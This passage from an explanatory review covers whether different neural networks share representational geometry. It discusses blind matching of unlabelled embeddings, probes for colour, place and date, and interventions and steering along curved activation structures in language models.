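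One of their arguments is that models can agree about things that don't exist, such as dragons. The English word "dragon" lies close to "serpent" and "monster", its Portuguese counterpart lies close to the Portuguese words for those things, and pictures of dragons lie close to pictures of serpents and monsters. Real dragons can't be the source of this agreement. Another argument is that some words describe the perceiver as much as the world. If you hold one hand in warm water and the other in cold, then put both in water at room temperature, the water will feel cold to the first hand and hot to the second. Models could agree perfectly about "hot" without having found anything fundamental.

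Ramidi and Scharp suggest instead that words, pixels and sounds occur together in similar patterns because people experience things together. They also consider whether standard methods of producing activation vectors impose a common form on different data, much as a ZIP archive does on different files. Other possible causes are how human brains process information and the conditions on Earth under which people produce all this data.

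Their objections are stronger against the idea that models are uncovering the fundamental nature of things than against Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument, whose conclusion is only that models learn which events occur together. Both sides attribute the agreement between models to patterns in what occurs together, but they disagree about whether these patterns are in the world or in human experience. It is hard to settle this with photographs and captions, because people chose what to photograph and what to write. Recordings that nobody selected, such as those from an automatic weather station, would be a better test.

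Agreement between models, however widespread, cannot by itself establish what their shared structure is about. If a hundred networks had the same distances as the original network A, that would show that the distances were not an accident of one set of starting weights, but the house, the shop and the station would still fit all of them. Landau and Keren worry that some of the reported agreement is spurious correlation. Shuffling the captions can rule out chance, but it cannot show whether the models' shared neighbours reflect similarities between things or similarities in how people describe them.

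## Tests that identify representations from relations alone, without labels

The surveys of trained models relied on knowing which caption belonged to which picture. A harder test, called blind matching, withholds that information. A researcher measures the distances within each of two sets of unlabelled points and tries to work out from those distances alone which points stand for the same item. This can succeed only if the relations among the points narrow down which point stands for which item.

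### How symmetries limit matching

In the original toy case, the dog, the cat and the car form a triangle with sides of 1, 3 and 3.16. No two sides are equal, so only one of the six ways to label the points reproduces all the distances. If only two sides were equal, two labellings would fit, and if all three were equal, all six would.

Two structures with the same distances have as many perfect matchings as either structure has symmetries, counting the symmetry that leaves every point in place. Applying each symmetry after any one perfect matching gives every perfect matching exactly once.

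Some language models arrange the days of the week roughly in a circle. If the seven points are equally spaced, the distances between them narrow the 5,040 possible labellings to 14, because Monday can be at any of the seven points and the week can run clockwise or anticlockwise. Any single point could still be any day. Knowing which point is Monday leaves two labellings, and knowing the day at a second point leaves one.

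Irregular spacing also rules out some labellings. If Saturday and Sunday were closer together than other neighbouring days, only two labellings would fit, one the mirror image of the other. We could then identify Wednesday, which is opposite the short gap, but we still couldn't tell Monday from Friday.

### Shuffled digits

Lässig, whose experiment with shuffled output units came up at the start, defines ambiguity as the conditional entropy

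H(*I* | *R*),

which is the uncertainty about the interpretation *I* that remains once we know the representation *R*. It is usually measured in bits. For the ring of days, the uncertainty about the whole labelling falls from 12.3 bits to 3.8. But the uncertainty about any single point stays at 2.8 bits, the most it can be with seven options. Lässig's interest comes from theories of consciousness. If a brain state alone determines an experience, the state for seeing a red square can't equally well be the state for seeing a green triangle, so it must be unambiguous in a way that a string of bits is not.

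Each digit network had two hidden layers of 50 units, so each output unit had 50 incoming weights. Lässig computed the cosine similarity between the incoming weights of every pair of output units, which gave a ten-by-ten table. For each of ten test networks, Lässig tried all 3,628,800 orderings of the output units and kept the one whose table was closest to the reference from the labelled networks.

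Lässig found an accuracy of 100 per cent in networks trained with dropout, 38 per cent in those trained without it, and 12 per cent in untrained networks, where guessing would give 10 per cent. Both kinds of trained network recognised digits about equally well. In the dropout network that Lässig examined in detail, the correct ordering fitted much better than any other. In the network without dropout, many wrong orderings fitted almost as well as the correct one, so its structure was nearly symmetric.

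Lässig reports the improvement from two output units to ten as a rise from one to ten times chance. This exaggerates the trend, because perfect accuracy with *k* units is always *k* times chance. Still, accuracy itself rose from 50 to 100 per cent, which supports the idea that richer structures are less ambiguous.

In another version, a small transformer learned to identify one unit's digit from the table of cosines, after training on 800 networks with known labels. It was right 75 per cent of the time for dropout networks and 25 per cent for ordinary ones. Its accuracy fell substantially when it received only the target unit's similarities to the other nine. Those nine units are also unlabelled, and the similarities among them help to identify which digit each one represents.

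The same method could partly recover where an input unit sits in the picture. From the similarities among input units' outgoing weights, a trained decoder predicted each pixel's distance from the centre with an R² of 0.844 for ordinary networks, 0.695 for dropout networks and about 0 for untrained networks, where 1 means perfect prediction. Lässig has no firm explanation for why dropout helped with digits but not with pixels. Distance is easier to predict than position, because the decoder doesn't have to distinguish a pixel from its mirror image, which is equally far from the centre. The edges of these pictures are nearly always blank, so the decoder may partly have learned to tell used inputs from unused ones.

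Lässig argues that these methods discover a pattern already in the networks. As evidence, Lässig points out that a reference made from networks with one arrangement of hidden layers also works for networks with another. Lässig is responding to the objection that the labelled networks supply the interpretation, much as a JPEG decoder does for a string of bits, and replies that a JPEG decoder follows an arbitrary convention.

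The match isn't arbitrary, as the reply says. If every network represented things in its own way, labels from five networks wouldn't help with a sixth. But the match establishes only that a unit in the sixth network has the same position among its neighbours as the unit for 7 has in the reference networks. Lässig knew from how the reference networks were trained that those units stand for 7.

Lässig acknowledges that the experiments really measure H(*I* | *R*, *C*), where *C* is the context, including the dataset and the kind of content to look for. Lässig suggests that a universal decoder could infer the context too, and reports that a classifier could tell 99.8 per cent of the time, from a dropout network's weights, whether the network had learned digits or items of clothing. But this classifier had only two options and learned from labelled examples of both.

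Lässig considers weights a stable substitute for activations in networks this simple. But stretching a hidden unit, as in the toy case, would change the cosines among the output units without changing any output. The cosines therefore depend on how training happened to scale the units as well as on what the network does.

### Matching as an assignment problem

Trying every ordering is feasible for ten items, but twenty items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Let X*ᵢⱼ* be the distance between items *i* and *j* in one space, and let π(*i*) be the item in the other space that we pair with *i*. Blind matching looks for the pairing that minimises

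Σ (X*ᵢⱼ* − Y*π(i)π(j)*)²,

where Y holds the distances in the other space and the sum runs over all pairs of items. Mathematicians call this a quadratic assignment problem. Each term depends on two pairings at once, so we can't judge whether a point is the dog without also deciding which point is the car. No known method solves every large problem of this kind in a reasonable time.

For example, suppose that three unlabelled points *p*, *q* and *r* have distances of 1.1 (*p* to *q*), 2.9 (*p* to *r*) and 3.2 (*q* to *r*). The labelling that best matches the toy case is dog, cat, car, with a cost of 0.02. Swapping the dog and the cat raises the cost to 0.12, and the other four labellings have costs between 7.2 and 9.1. The car is therefore easy to identify, but the dog and the cat are easy to confuse because they are almost equally far from the car. If the second network had put the dog slightly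 further from the car than the cat is, the wrong labelling would have had the lowest cost.

In *It's a (Blind) Match!*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) matched pictures to words without labels. For each class in a set of photographs, they averaged a vision model's activation vectors over the class's pictures, and a language model's vectors over several phrases naming the class. They then looked for the pairing of picture and word averages that best matched the relations within each set. With ten classes, they could find this pairing exactly. Most of the models did better than the 10 per cent accuracy expected by chance. DINOv2, which learns from pictures without any text, did best, with 80 per cent on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 100 per cent on the same classes in sharper photographs.

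Accuracy sometimes varied widely between samples. With one language model, DINOv2's accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged 69.5 per cent, with a standard deviation of 24 points across random samples of the photographs. Approximate search methods could also miss the best pairing. In one case, the best pairing was entirely correct, but two standard methods stopped at worse pairings and got only 33.5 and 38 per cent of the classes right. A failed match therefore doesn't show that the relations are ambiguous unless we know that the search found the best pairing.

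For larger problems, Schnaus and colleagues looked for subsets of classes on which the two spaces agreed especially well, and accurately matched many of those with fewer than 40 classes. They needed the correct pairing to choose these subsets, so the result shows that such subsets exist but not that they can be found without labels. In a more realistic test, they used an algorithm to sort the CIFAR-10 photographs into ten clusters, then matched the clusters with the ten class names. This classified up to 51.1 per cent of the photographs correctly without any labelled photographs.

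Some of the shared structure may be superficial. Schnaus and colleagues found that shuffling captions steadily reduced the agreement between pictures and text even when an untrained network or raw pixel values represented the pictures, although the agreement was much weaker in these cases. They suggest that similar things often appear against similar backgrounds, such as animals in green landscapes. A vision model could then place two animal classes close together partly because their backgrounds look alike.

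### Matching by order

*RankAlign* (Zhao, Fiorucci and Ballan, 2026) replaces every similarity with its rank before matching. The paper proves that the correct pairing is the only one with the best score if there are at least three items and both spaces rank all pairs of items in the same order, with no ties. Having no ties rules out exact symmetries, which would require some pairs to be equally similar.

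A second theorem covers spaces that agree only partly. Let *e* be the size of the difference between the two tables of ranks under the correct pairing, and let *d* be the size of the change that a mistaken relabelling makes to one table. The correct pairing beats the mistaken one by at least

*d*(*d*/2 − *e*).

A mistaken relabelling can therefore win only if *d* is at most 2*e*, which makes the idea of a near-symmetry precise. An exact symmetry has a *d* of zero, so it can't be ruled out however closely the spaces agree. If a relabelling changes the structure a lot, *d* is large, and the relabelling could win only if the spaces disagreed a lot.

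The table compares the two methods on classes from CIFAR-100, using the search algorithm that Schnaus and colleagues had developed.

| Number of classes | Matching by similarity values | Matching by ranks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 77% | 98% |
| 70 | 42% | 91% |
| 100 | 15% | 79% |

The version in the experiments also uses the order of each item's neighbours, which the proof of a unique best pairing doesn't cover. The vision model was CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, so the two spaces weren't independent. The size of the improvement is a little surprising, because Shi and colleagues found that, in captioned pictures, adjusting one model's distances without changing their order removed almost none of the mismatch between vision and language. Ranks may help here for another reason, such as limiting the influence of a few extreme values.

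### Colours and Gromov–Wasserstein transport

Instead of giving every item exactly one partner, Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport allows partial matches. It looks for a table Γ, where Γ*ᵢₖ* is the weight with which item *i* in one space matches item *k* in the other, that minimises

Σ (D*ᵢⱼ* − D′*ₖₗ*)² Γ*ᵢₖ* Γ*ⱼₗ*,

where D and D′ hold the distances and the sum runs over all *i*, *j*, *k* and *l*. A pair of matches is cheap if the two items are as far apart in one space as their partners are in the other. When Γ gives each item a single partner, this becomes the assignment problem above. Partial matches make it possible to improve a solution gradually, but the search can still get stuck.

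Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, used this method to compare people and language models. In their data, 426 people with typical colour vision had rated how different 93 colours look, two at a time. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the same pairs, giving each colour as a hex code, the six-character code that web pages use. They also calculated distances in two standard colour spaces, RGB and LAB. For each comparison, they ran 500 searches and kept the solution with the smallest mismatch between the two sets of differences, which they could identify without labels.

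| Compared with typical colour vision | RSA correlation | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |

Random matching would pair about 1.1 per cent of colours correctly. LAB correlates with human judgments nearly as well as GPT-4 does, but blind matching almost completely fails for LAB. The judgments of red-green colour-blind people also correlated fairly highly with those of people with typical vision, yet only 7.5 per cent of their colours matched. Kawakita and colleagues conclude that blind matching reveals detailed differences that correlation misses.

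That is a fair conclusion about GPT-4, whose ratings must preserve the arrangement quite precisely to produce so many correct matches. The low matching rates are harder to interpret because hues form a ring. If a rotated or reflected ring fits slightly better than the correct one, nearly every match will be wrong even though the two structures are similar. LAB has a higher correlation than GPT-3.5 but a lower matching rate, so neither measure is simply a stricter version of the other.

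The study also compares the models' written ratings rather than their activations, which OpenAI had not made available for GPT-4. It shows that GPT-4 can reproduce human judgments of colour, but a model could do so even if its activation vectors for colours were arranged differently.

### Translating between text models

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) went beyond small, fixed sets such as classes and colours. They studied models that turn a whole text into one vector, called an embedding. They gave each of two models a different set of a million texts, then trained a translator to convert one model's vectors into the other's without any matching pairs.

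Their method, vec2vec, trains the translator against a second network, which is trained to distinguish translated vectors from real ones. A translator could pass this test by producing realistic vectors for the wrong texts, so the method adds two requirements. Vectors translated there and back must return to roughly where they started, and translation must preserve the relations between vectors, measured by their inner products. When Jha and colleagues removed either requirement, the translator they tested never picked out the right text.

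For pairs of ordinary text models, the translated vector was closer to the correct vector than to any of 8,191 others in 82 to 100 per cent of cases. Accuracy was much lower on medical records, which differ greatly from the question-and-answer texts used in training, ranging from 1 to 60 per cent for models built on different underlying networks. Translating into CLIP's space succeeded in at most 35 per cent of cases. Someone who has stolen a database of vectors from an unknown model could still use the method to learn what the texts were about, by translating the vectors into a familiar model's space. For some pairs of models, Jha and colleagues recovered some information about as many as 80 per cent of a sample of emails.

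The main figures come from the best of several training runs. When Jha and colleagues tested fifteen runs for a pair of unrelated models, only three reached 80 per cent accuracy in the time allowed. Gromov–Wasserstein transport performed near chance on unrelated models, even though both sets of vectors came from the same texts.

Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues later showed, in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026), that these failures came from the search. They reran vec2vec on ten pairs of text models and averaged over all the runs, since someone without labels can't tell which run is best. They measured the share of texts that a method ranks above the correct one, which is 0 for a perfect match and 0.5 for guessing. Vec2vec's average error was 0.41, close to guessing. An improved version of a simpler method reduced the error to 0.0000, so the text models' relations were sufficient to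 match the texts.

### Individual pictures and captions

The simpler method looks for a rotation that lays one cloud of points over the other, as Procrustes distance does, but without known pairs. It first groups each cloud into 30 clusters and matches the clusters by CKA. It then alternates between pairing individual points under the current rotation and finding the best rotation for those pairs.

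Schnaus and colleagues used this to match photographs with captions, fitting the rotation on pictures and captions that did not belong together. Over 21 pairs of a vision and a language model, the average error was 0.154, so about 154 of every 1,000 captions ranked above the correct one. CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned pictures, has an error of 0.0006. Without matched pairs, the method usually finds the right kind of scene but not the right caption. This fits Koepke and colleagues' finding that vision and language models share a broad layout but differ in the details.

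When the captions and photographs came from different collections, the error was only moderately higher, at 0.236, so the method doesn't depend on a hidden one-to-one pairing between the two sets. It worked better for models with a higher CKA, both here and in fields such as biology and astronomy.

Combining several models improves the match. In *From Pairwise to Collective*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran seven versions of vision models on the same pictures and three text models on the same captions. They merged the vision models into one space and the text models into another, then matched the two spaces once. When they matched the models pair by pair, 68 of 105 attempts had an error above 0.05. With merged spaces, none did, and the average error fell from 0.146 to 0.010. The merged spaces were also more similar to each other, with a CKA of 0.73 compared with at most 0.68 for any single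 pair, probably because merging cancels some of each model's peculiarities. Lässig's reference table was likewise an average of several networks.

Yin and colleagues also used the successful maps to find out why the others had failed. In 44 of 48 moderately bad cases, the better map scored higher on the original pair's own measure of fit, so the search had missed it. But in 15 of 17 cases where the match was close to guessing, the wrong map fit the relations better by the same measure, so a more thorough search would not have helped.

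The same thing happened with X-rays and other medical images paired with captions, and with molecules paired with descriptions. A rotation fitted with the true pairs had an error of 0.15 for the medical images and 0.056 for the molecules, so the spaces were partly compatible. But the maps that scored best on the measure of fit were no more accurate than guessing, so in these domains the pairing that best preserves the relations is not the correct one.

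### What a successful match identifies

Blind matching always returns an answer, so given ten vectors for animals and ten for kitchen tools, it would pair each animal with a tool in whatever arrangement fit best overall. Schnaus and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet reliably tell from unpaired data alone whether two spaces are similar enough to match, because measures such as CKA require known pairs. Yin and colleagues propose checking whether maps fitted separately for other pairs of models support the same matches. The check flagged the failures on medical images and molecules. But a cutoff chosen on one collection of photographs wrongly rejected 13 of 20 good maps on another, so a researcher would still need some labelled data to set it.

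The researchers also chose which items the algorithm would match, giving it class names for photographs of those classes, or colours for colours. This restriction accounts for much of the method's success. By Newman's argument, without any restriction on the domain or its relations, every set of distances has a perfect match somewhere. Within a suitable domain, a correct blind match is strong evidence that the relations distinguish the items. Guessing would get all ten CIFAR-10 classes right only about once in 3.6 million attempts.

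Matching two structures identifies a point only by pairing it with a point in the other structure, so any label has to come from there. Yin and colleagues matched English sentences from TED talks with Chinese ones, using a map fitted on sentences that were not translations of each other. The map ranked the correct translation first for 89.5 per cent of the English sentences, close to the 92.9 per cent for a map fitted with known translations. Someone who could read neither language could use the map to match the sentences but would still not know what any of them was about.

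## Correspondences with colour, space and time, and tests of whether networks use them

Besides comparing networks with each other, researchers compare activations with things they can measure independently, such as how colours look or where cities are. A close match could arise by chance or, as Williams warns, as a by-product of patterns in text that mirror the world. Even if the match has another cause, the network may not use it.

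### Colour words

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, studied BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three language models trained only on text. They took the 18 colour words that Americans used most often to name 330 standard colour samples. They located each word in CIELAB, a colour space in which distance corresponds to how different two colours look. They computed each word's activation vector by averaging over 366 sentences, such as "the skirt is red", changing only the colour word from one colour to the next.

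Abdou and colleagues then compared the two sets of similarities using RSA with Kendall's rank correlation, which takes two pairs of colours at a time and checks whether the same pair is more alike in both the model and the colour space. BERT's best layer scored 0.24, which means the order matched in roughly 62 per cent of comparisons, and its average over all layers was 0.19. ELECTRA's best layer scored 0.23. When they shuffled the colours, no correlation remained significant, so chance is an unlikely explanation despite the small number of words.

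The evidence against the other explanation is much weaker. Abdou and colleagues ran the same test on fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector based on the words it usually appears with. FastText scored 0.23, almost the same as BERT's best layer. Simple counts of which words occur within three places of each other scored 0.17. RoBERTa reached 0.33 in one layer when given colour words without a sentence, but its average over all layers in that condition was near zero.

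Abdou and colleagues also trained a linear map to predict a sample's CIELAB coordinates from activations. They scored it by the share of variance it explained, minus the share it explained when they shuffled the coordinates. BERT and ELECTRA scored 0.76 and 0.78, compared with 0.70 to 0.72 for the text statistics. These scores are hard to interpret because each sample's vector was an average of the vectors for the words people had used to name it. People tend to give similar names to samples that look alike, so those samples would have similar vectors even if every word's vector were random. Giving each word a random vector would reveal this problem, which shuffling the coordinates can't do.

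### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a literal map of the world in Llama-2. They gave the model the name of a place, person or event and recorded the activation vector at the last token of the name. They then trained a linear probe, which predicts a coordinate or a date from a weighted sum of the units, and tested it on new names. (Williams mistakenly describes them as training the language models. They trained only the probes.)

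For the largest Llama-2 model, R² was 0.91 for the coordinates of places worldwide, 0.84 for the years historical figures died, and 0.89 for the release dates of songs, films and books. It was only 0.36 for places within New York City, many of which are obscure. More flexible, nonlinear probes did little better.

A linear probe works equally well however the network scales its units, so this evidence does not depend on a choice of distance. But the probe learns from coordinates that the researchers supply, and the map may come from those coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark describe a model that has one direction for each country and no information about where the countries are. A probe could still assign each direction the latitude of its country and produce a good map.

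Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when training the probe. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Guessing would give 0.5. The share was 0.07 when the probe had seen other places in the country and 0.16 when it had not. The probe tended to put an unseen country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark consider this weak evidence that the model represents position, since directions for regions larger than a country could produce the same result.

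### Controls for patterns in text

Accurate predictions for thousands of new names can't be due to chance, but they might be due to patterns in text. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this by replacing the language model's activations with fixed vectors that reflect only which words occur together. The study used the same places, people and type of probe as Gurnee and Tegmark's. GloVe, like fastText, has one vector per word, so Barenholtz averaged the vectors for the words in each name. Averaging can't distinguish places with the same name, so Barenholtz also used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article.

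| Source of the vectors | R² for latitude and longitude | Typical (median) error | Correlation with latitude within countries | R² for year of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 and 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one per article | 0.79 and 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 and 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 and 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 | 0.82 |

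Most of the variation in latitude and longitude is between countries. Guessing the average position of each place's country would give an R² of about 0.96, higher than Llama-2's. A high R² therefore mainly indicates that a probe puts places in roughly the right country, and word associations can provide much of the information needed for that. Places in the same country share a language and institutions, and even spelling gives information about location. Barenholtz found that the vectors for eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt", while those for western places were closer to the names of American universities. When Barenholtz left out a whole continent, every set of vectors gave worse predictions than the continent's average position would have.

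This makes R² poor evidence for a map, but it doesn't show that Llama-2 has only word associations. Wikipedia2Vec had two advantages, because each name was already matched to the exact place it referred to, and the model was trained on the source of most of the place names. Its typical error was also twice Pythia's, although their R² was about the same. After Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2's activations that a place's country could predict, a new probe still ordered places within countries, with a correlation of 0.55 for latitude.

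Fixed word vectors also can't fully separate the two explanations, because they may have learned the layout of the world from text. A better control would use cases where relations in the world differ from relations in text. Two towns a few kilometres apart on either side of a border may appear in very different kinds of text, while two distant towns in one country may appear in similar text. Likewise, some colour words may occur in similar sentences although the colours look different.

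### Changing the activations

A probe can show that information is present but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, a researcher changes an activation vector while the model runs and lets the later layers continue from there. If a model answers calendar questions using a circle of days, moving its activation from Monday's position to Thursday's should change its answer to "What day is two days from Monday?" from Wednesday to Saturday. The researcher should also try changes of the same size in other directions, because any large enough change will disrupt a model.

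Gurnee and Tegmark tried this on a single neuron in Llama-2-7B whose activation correlated with release dates at 0.77. They gave the model a title and its creator, followed by "was written in 19", and fixed the neuron at different values. This could change the predicted decade for each of the song, film and book they tested. But the neuron may affect which digits follow "19" without representing a date. When they switched it off, only two of the ten predictions in Wikipedia text that worsened most were digits in a date, and most of the rest were parts of titles.

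### Circles of days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months around another. They tested whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to answer questions like "Two days from Monday is". Mistral correctly answered 31 of 49 day questions and 125 of 144 month questions. Llama correctly answered 29 and 143, respectively.

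Engels and colleagues found the plane containing the circle, moved the activation from one day's position to another's, and set the rest of the vector to its average over all questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire vector with one from a question about the other day. When they also tried positions inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the answer depended mostly on the angle around the circle.

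These experiments are good evidence that the plane contains information about which day the question mentions, and that the models use this information. They don't show that the models add two days by moving two steps around the circle. A model could instead identify the day and look up the answer in a table, in which case the order of the days around the circle would not matter.

A circle can also be present without helping a network answer such questions. GPT-2 got 8 of the 49 questions about days right and 10 of the 144 about months, when guessing would give 7 and 12. Engels and colleagues also cite Hanna and colleagues, who found that GPT-2 arranged the numbers from 0 to 100 in a U shape that had no causal role in the task they studied.

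Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, investigated how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month is six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than moving six steps around the circle of months. It does the addition in layer 18, at the last token of the question. The circle of months is present at the word "August", but Feucht and colleagues couldn't reliably find one at the last token until layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

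To test this, the researchers located the part of the activation vector that carries the result and copied it from one prompt to another. When they copied it from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". This worked about as often as the model normally answers such questions correctly. It also worked at least 40 per cent of the time for days and hours.

Copying in the other direction, from a question about months into a sum, made the model output the predicted number in over 60 per cent of cases and never a month. This figure includes answers that were too high by 100, such as 114 instead of 14, which Feucht and colleagues can't fully explain. The copied results also differed for 9 and 21, though both lead to September. These numbers would be the same point on a circle of twelve months, so the model can't be storing the sum on that circle.

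The model does use circles for the addition, but they represent the remainders when the sum is divided by numbers such as 2, 5 and 10, and are unrelated to the calendar. For 14, these remainders are 0, 4 and 4. Feucht and colleagues located the circles using ordinary sums. When they changed the positions on the circles, the model's answers about months shifted as predicted. They had to make the circles ten times larger than normal to get this effect, which suggests that the model has other information about the sum too. The addition depends mainly on 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in layer 18. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86 per cent.

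This is compatible with the findings of Engels and colleagues, who intervened at the word for the day or month, before the addition. The circle may help the model identify the starting month, or convert 14 to February, a step that Feucht and colleagues did not study. Feucht and colleagues also tested only one model and only questions that count forwards. But it was wrong to infer from the circle that the model adds months by moving around it.

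### Counting characters

The most detailed account of a model using a curved structure is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which researchers at Anthropic first published in October 2025. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. In one example, lines can hold 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line. This is difficult because the model receives tokens, which don't indicate how many characters they contain.

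A linear probe predicted the number of characters so far with an R² of 0.985, but the average activation vectors for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve rather than a straight line. Six dimensions contain 95 per cent of their variation. Gurnee and colleagues explain that if the 150 points lay on a line, either neighbouring points would be too close to tell apart or some vectors would have to be extremely long. A curve can keep neighbouring points apart while all the vectors have similar lengths.

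The model uses attention heads to compare the count with the line width, which it represents on a second curve. These components bring information from earlier tokens to the current one by comparing the tokens' vectors. Some heads rotate one curve relative to the other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The highest cosine similarity between a count and a width is about 0.25 before the rotation and nearly 1 after it. These heads therefore respond strongly when the line is almost full. Different heads respond most at different distances from the end of the line, and together they estimate how many characters are left. Compared with the earlier study of capitals, this is much more direct evidence that a model's processing responds to a relation between activation vectors.

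Gurnee and colleagues confirmed that the model uses the curve. When they removed the dimensions that contain it, the model's predictions got much worse only where the next token should have been a line break. They compared this with removing the same number of random dimensions. They also replaced the count in the example with other counts by changing only the curve's six dimensions, which changed whether the model started a new line.

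Gurnee and colleagues used their understanding of the mechanism to create something like an optical illusion. Some of the heads that count characters attend to the last line break, but in files that record changes to computer code, they attend to the symbols "@@" instead. Inserting "@@" into the example, without changing the length of the line, made the heads attend to it and disrupted the prediction of a line break. The researchers then tried 180 pairs of characters. A line break remained the most likely next token for most pairs, and most of the few that disrupted the prediction were common in code.

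Here the quantity is a property of the text itself, and the model's success depends on it, so there is no need to ask whether the curve represents text or the world. The model also does more than count tokens. The heads first multiply the number of tokens by an average length of about four characters, then correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than average, which would be unnecessary if they were only counting tokens.

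Although the task was well defined, Gurnee and colleagues at first made little progress in finding the structure with probes and interventions alone, because they didn't know which quantities the model represented or at which tokens. It is still unclear how the model works out the line width when earlier lines have different lengths.

### Steering along a curve

*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) uses Gurnee and Tegmark's data and reports a curve for release dates in Llama-2-7B and a similar structure for places in the United States. (A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, or its equivalent in more dimensions.) Such curves matter for steering, which changes a model's behaviour by changing its activations. The usual method adds a fixed vector, which moves the activation in a straight line and can take it off the curve. If seven days are equally spaced around a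 circle, the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 22 per cent of the radius from the centre. A path around the circle instead passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of path in Llama 3.1 8B. The model answered questions such as which day is four days after Monday, or how old someone is if they are five years older than a seven-year-old. For each task, they fitted one curve to the average activations for each answer and another to the model's average output probabilities.

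The first two numeric columns below show how well distances between activations correlate with distances along the output curve. The last two show how far the outputs deviated from that curve during steering, so lower is better.

| Task | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance | Steering along the curve | Steering in a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
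| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

When Wurgaft and colleagues steered along the curve from one day to another, the most likely answer changed to each day in between, in order. When they steered along a straight line instead, it jumped between days that aren't adjacent. They also searched for activations that would make the outputs follow their normal curve. On all four tasks, the resulting path was closer to the activation curve than a straight line was, though the match was weaker for ages (an R² of 0.47) than for the other tasks (0.75 to 0.78).

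These results are a reason for caution about relational readings that use straight-line distances, as most RSA does. For ages, those distances were only weakly related to how the model's answers differed. The experiments are weaker evidence about how the model reaches its answers, because Wurgaft and colleagues changed the activations in layer 28 of 32, well after layer 18, where Feucht and colleagues found the addition. By layer 28, the model mostly has to turn its answer into a word. The straight path also passes through activations that don't normally occur, so strange outputs there may not be good evidence about normal processing.

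*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar distortion in a model that predicts numbers from a bell curve. Steering in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700 made the predicted bell curve much too wide by the time its mean reached 500. Steering along the curved structure kept the width about right.

Wurgaft and colleagues extended their method to a network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. Steering the activations along the curve moved the car smoothly uphill, while steering them along the straight path produced blurred or ambiguous cars. The frames are better evidence than the match between the activation and output curves, because the researchers calculated the output probabilities from distances between activations, which partly guaranteed that match.

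Wurgaft and colleagues could fit the curve only if they knew the correct answer for each activation and whether the answers formed a loop or a line. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) introduced a version that needs neither labelled averages nor a prescribed shape. It reliably produced the intended answer on four arithmetic tasks, but it followed more natural paths than other methods only when a task had relatively few possible answers.

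### World, text or task

A successful intervention can show that a relation matters to a model's computation but leave open whether the relation is about the world, the text or the task. In another experiment, for example, Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to the positions on a five-by-five grid and gave the model a long list of words produced by moving randomly between neighbouring positions. The activations formed a curved sheet with the layout of the grid, and distances along the sheet correlated at 0.99 with distances between the model's outputs. Steering in one direction along the sheet moved the predicted word up or down the grid with little sideways movement.

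The model's only evidence of this grid was the order of the words in the prompt, so activations can have an orderly geometry and be steered successfully without representing anything outside the text. The same could be true of the days of the week. Their order in time matches both the order in which people list them and the correct answers to the questions, so moving an activation from Monday to Thursday should have the same effect whichever of these it represents.

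Interventions can distinguish between two possible contents when the two would lead to different outputs. Feucht and colleagues could tell that the result in layer 18 was a number and not a month because 9 and 21 are different numbers but lead to the same month. Williams's proposed experiment on capital cities would use the same approach to distinguish content about the world from content about text. The interventions on release dates, days and months don't include such a comparison.
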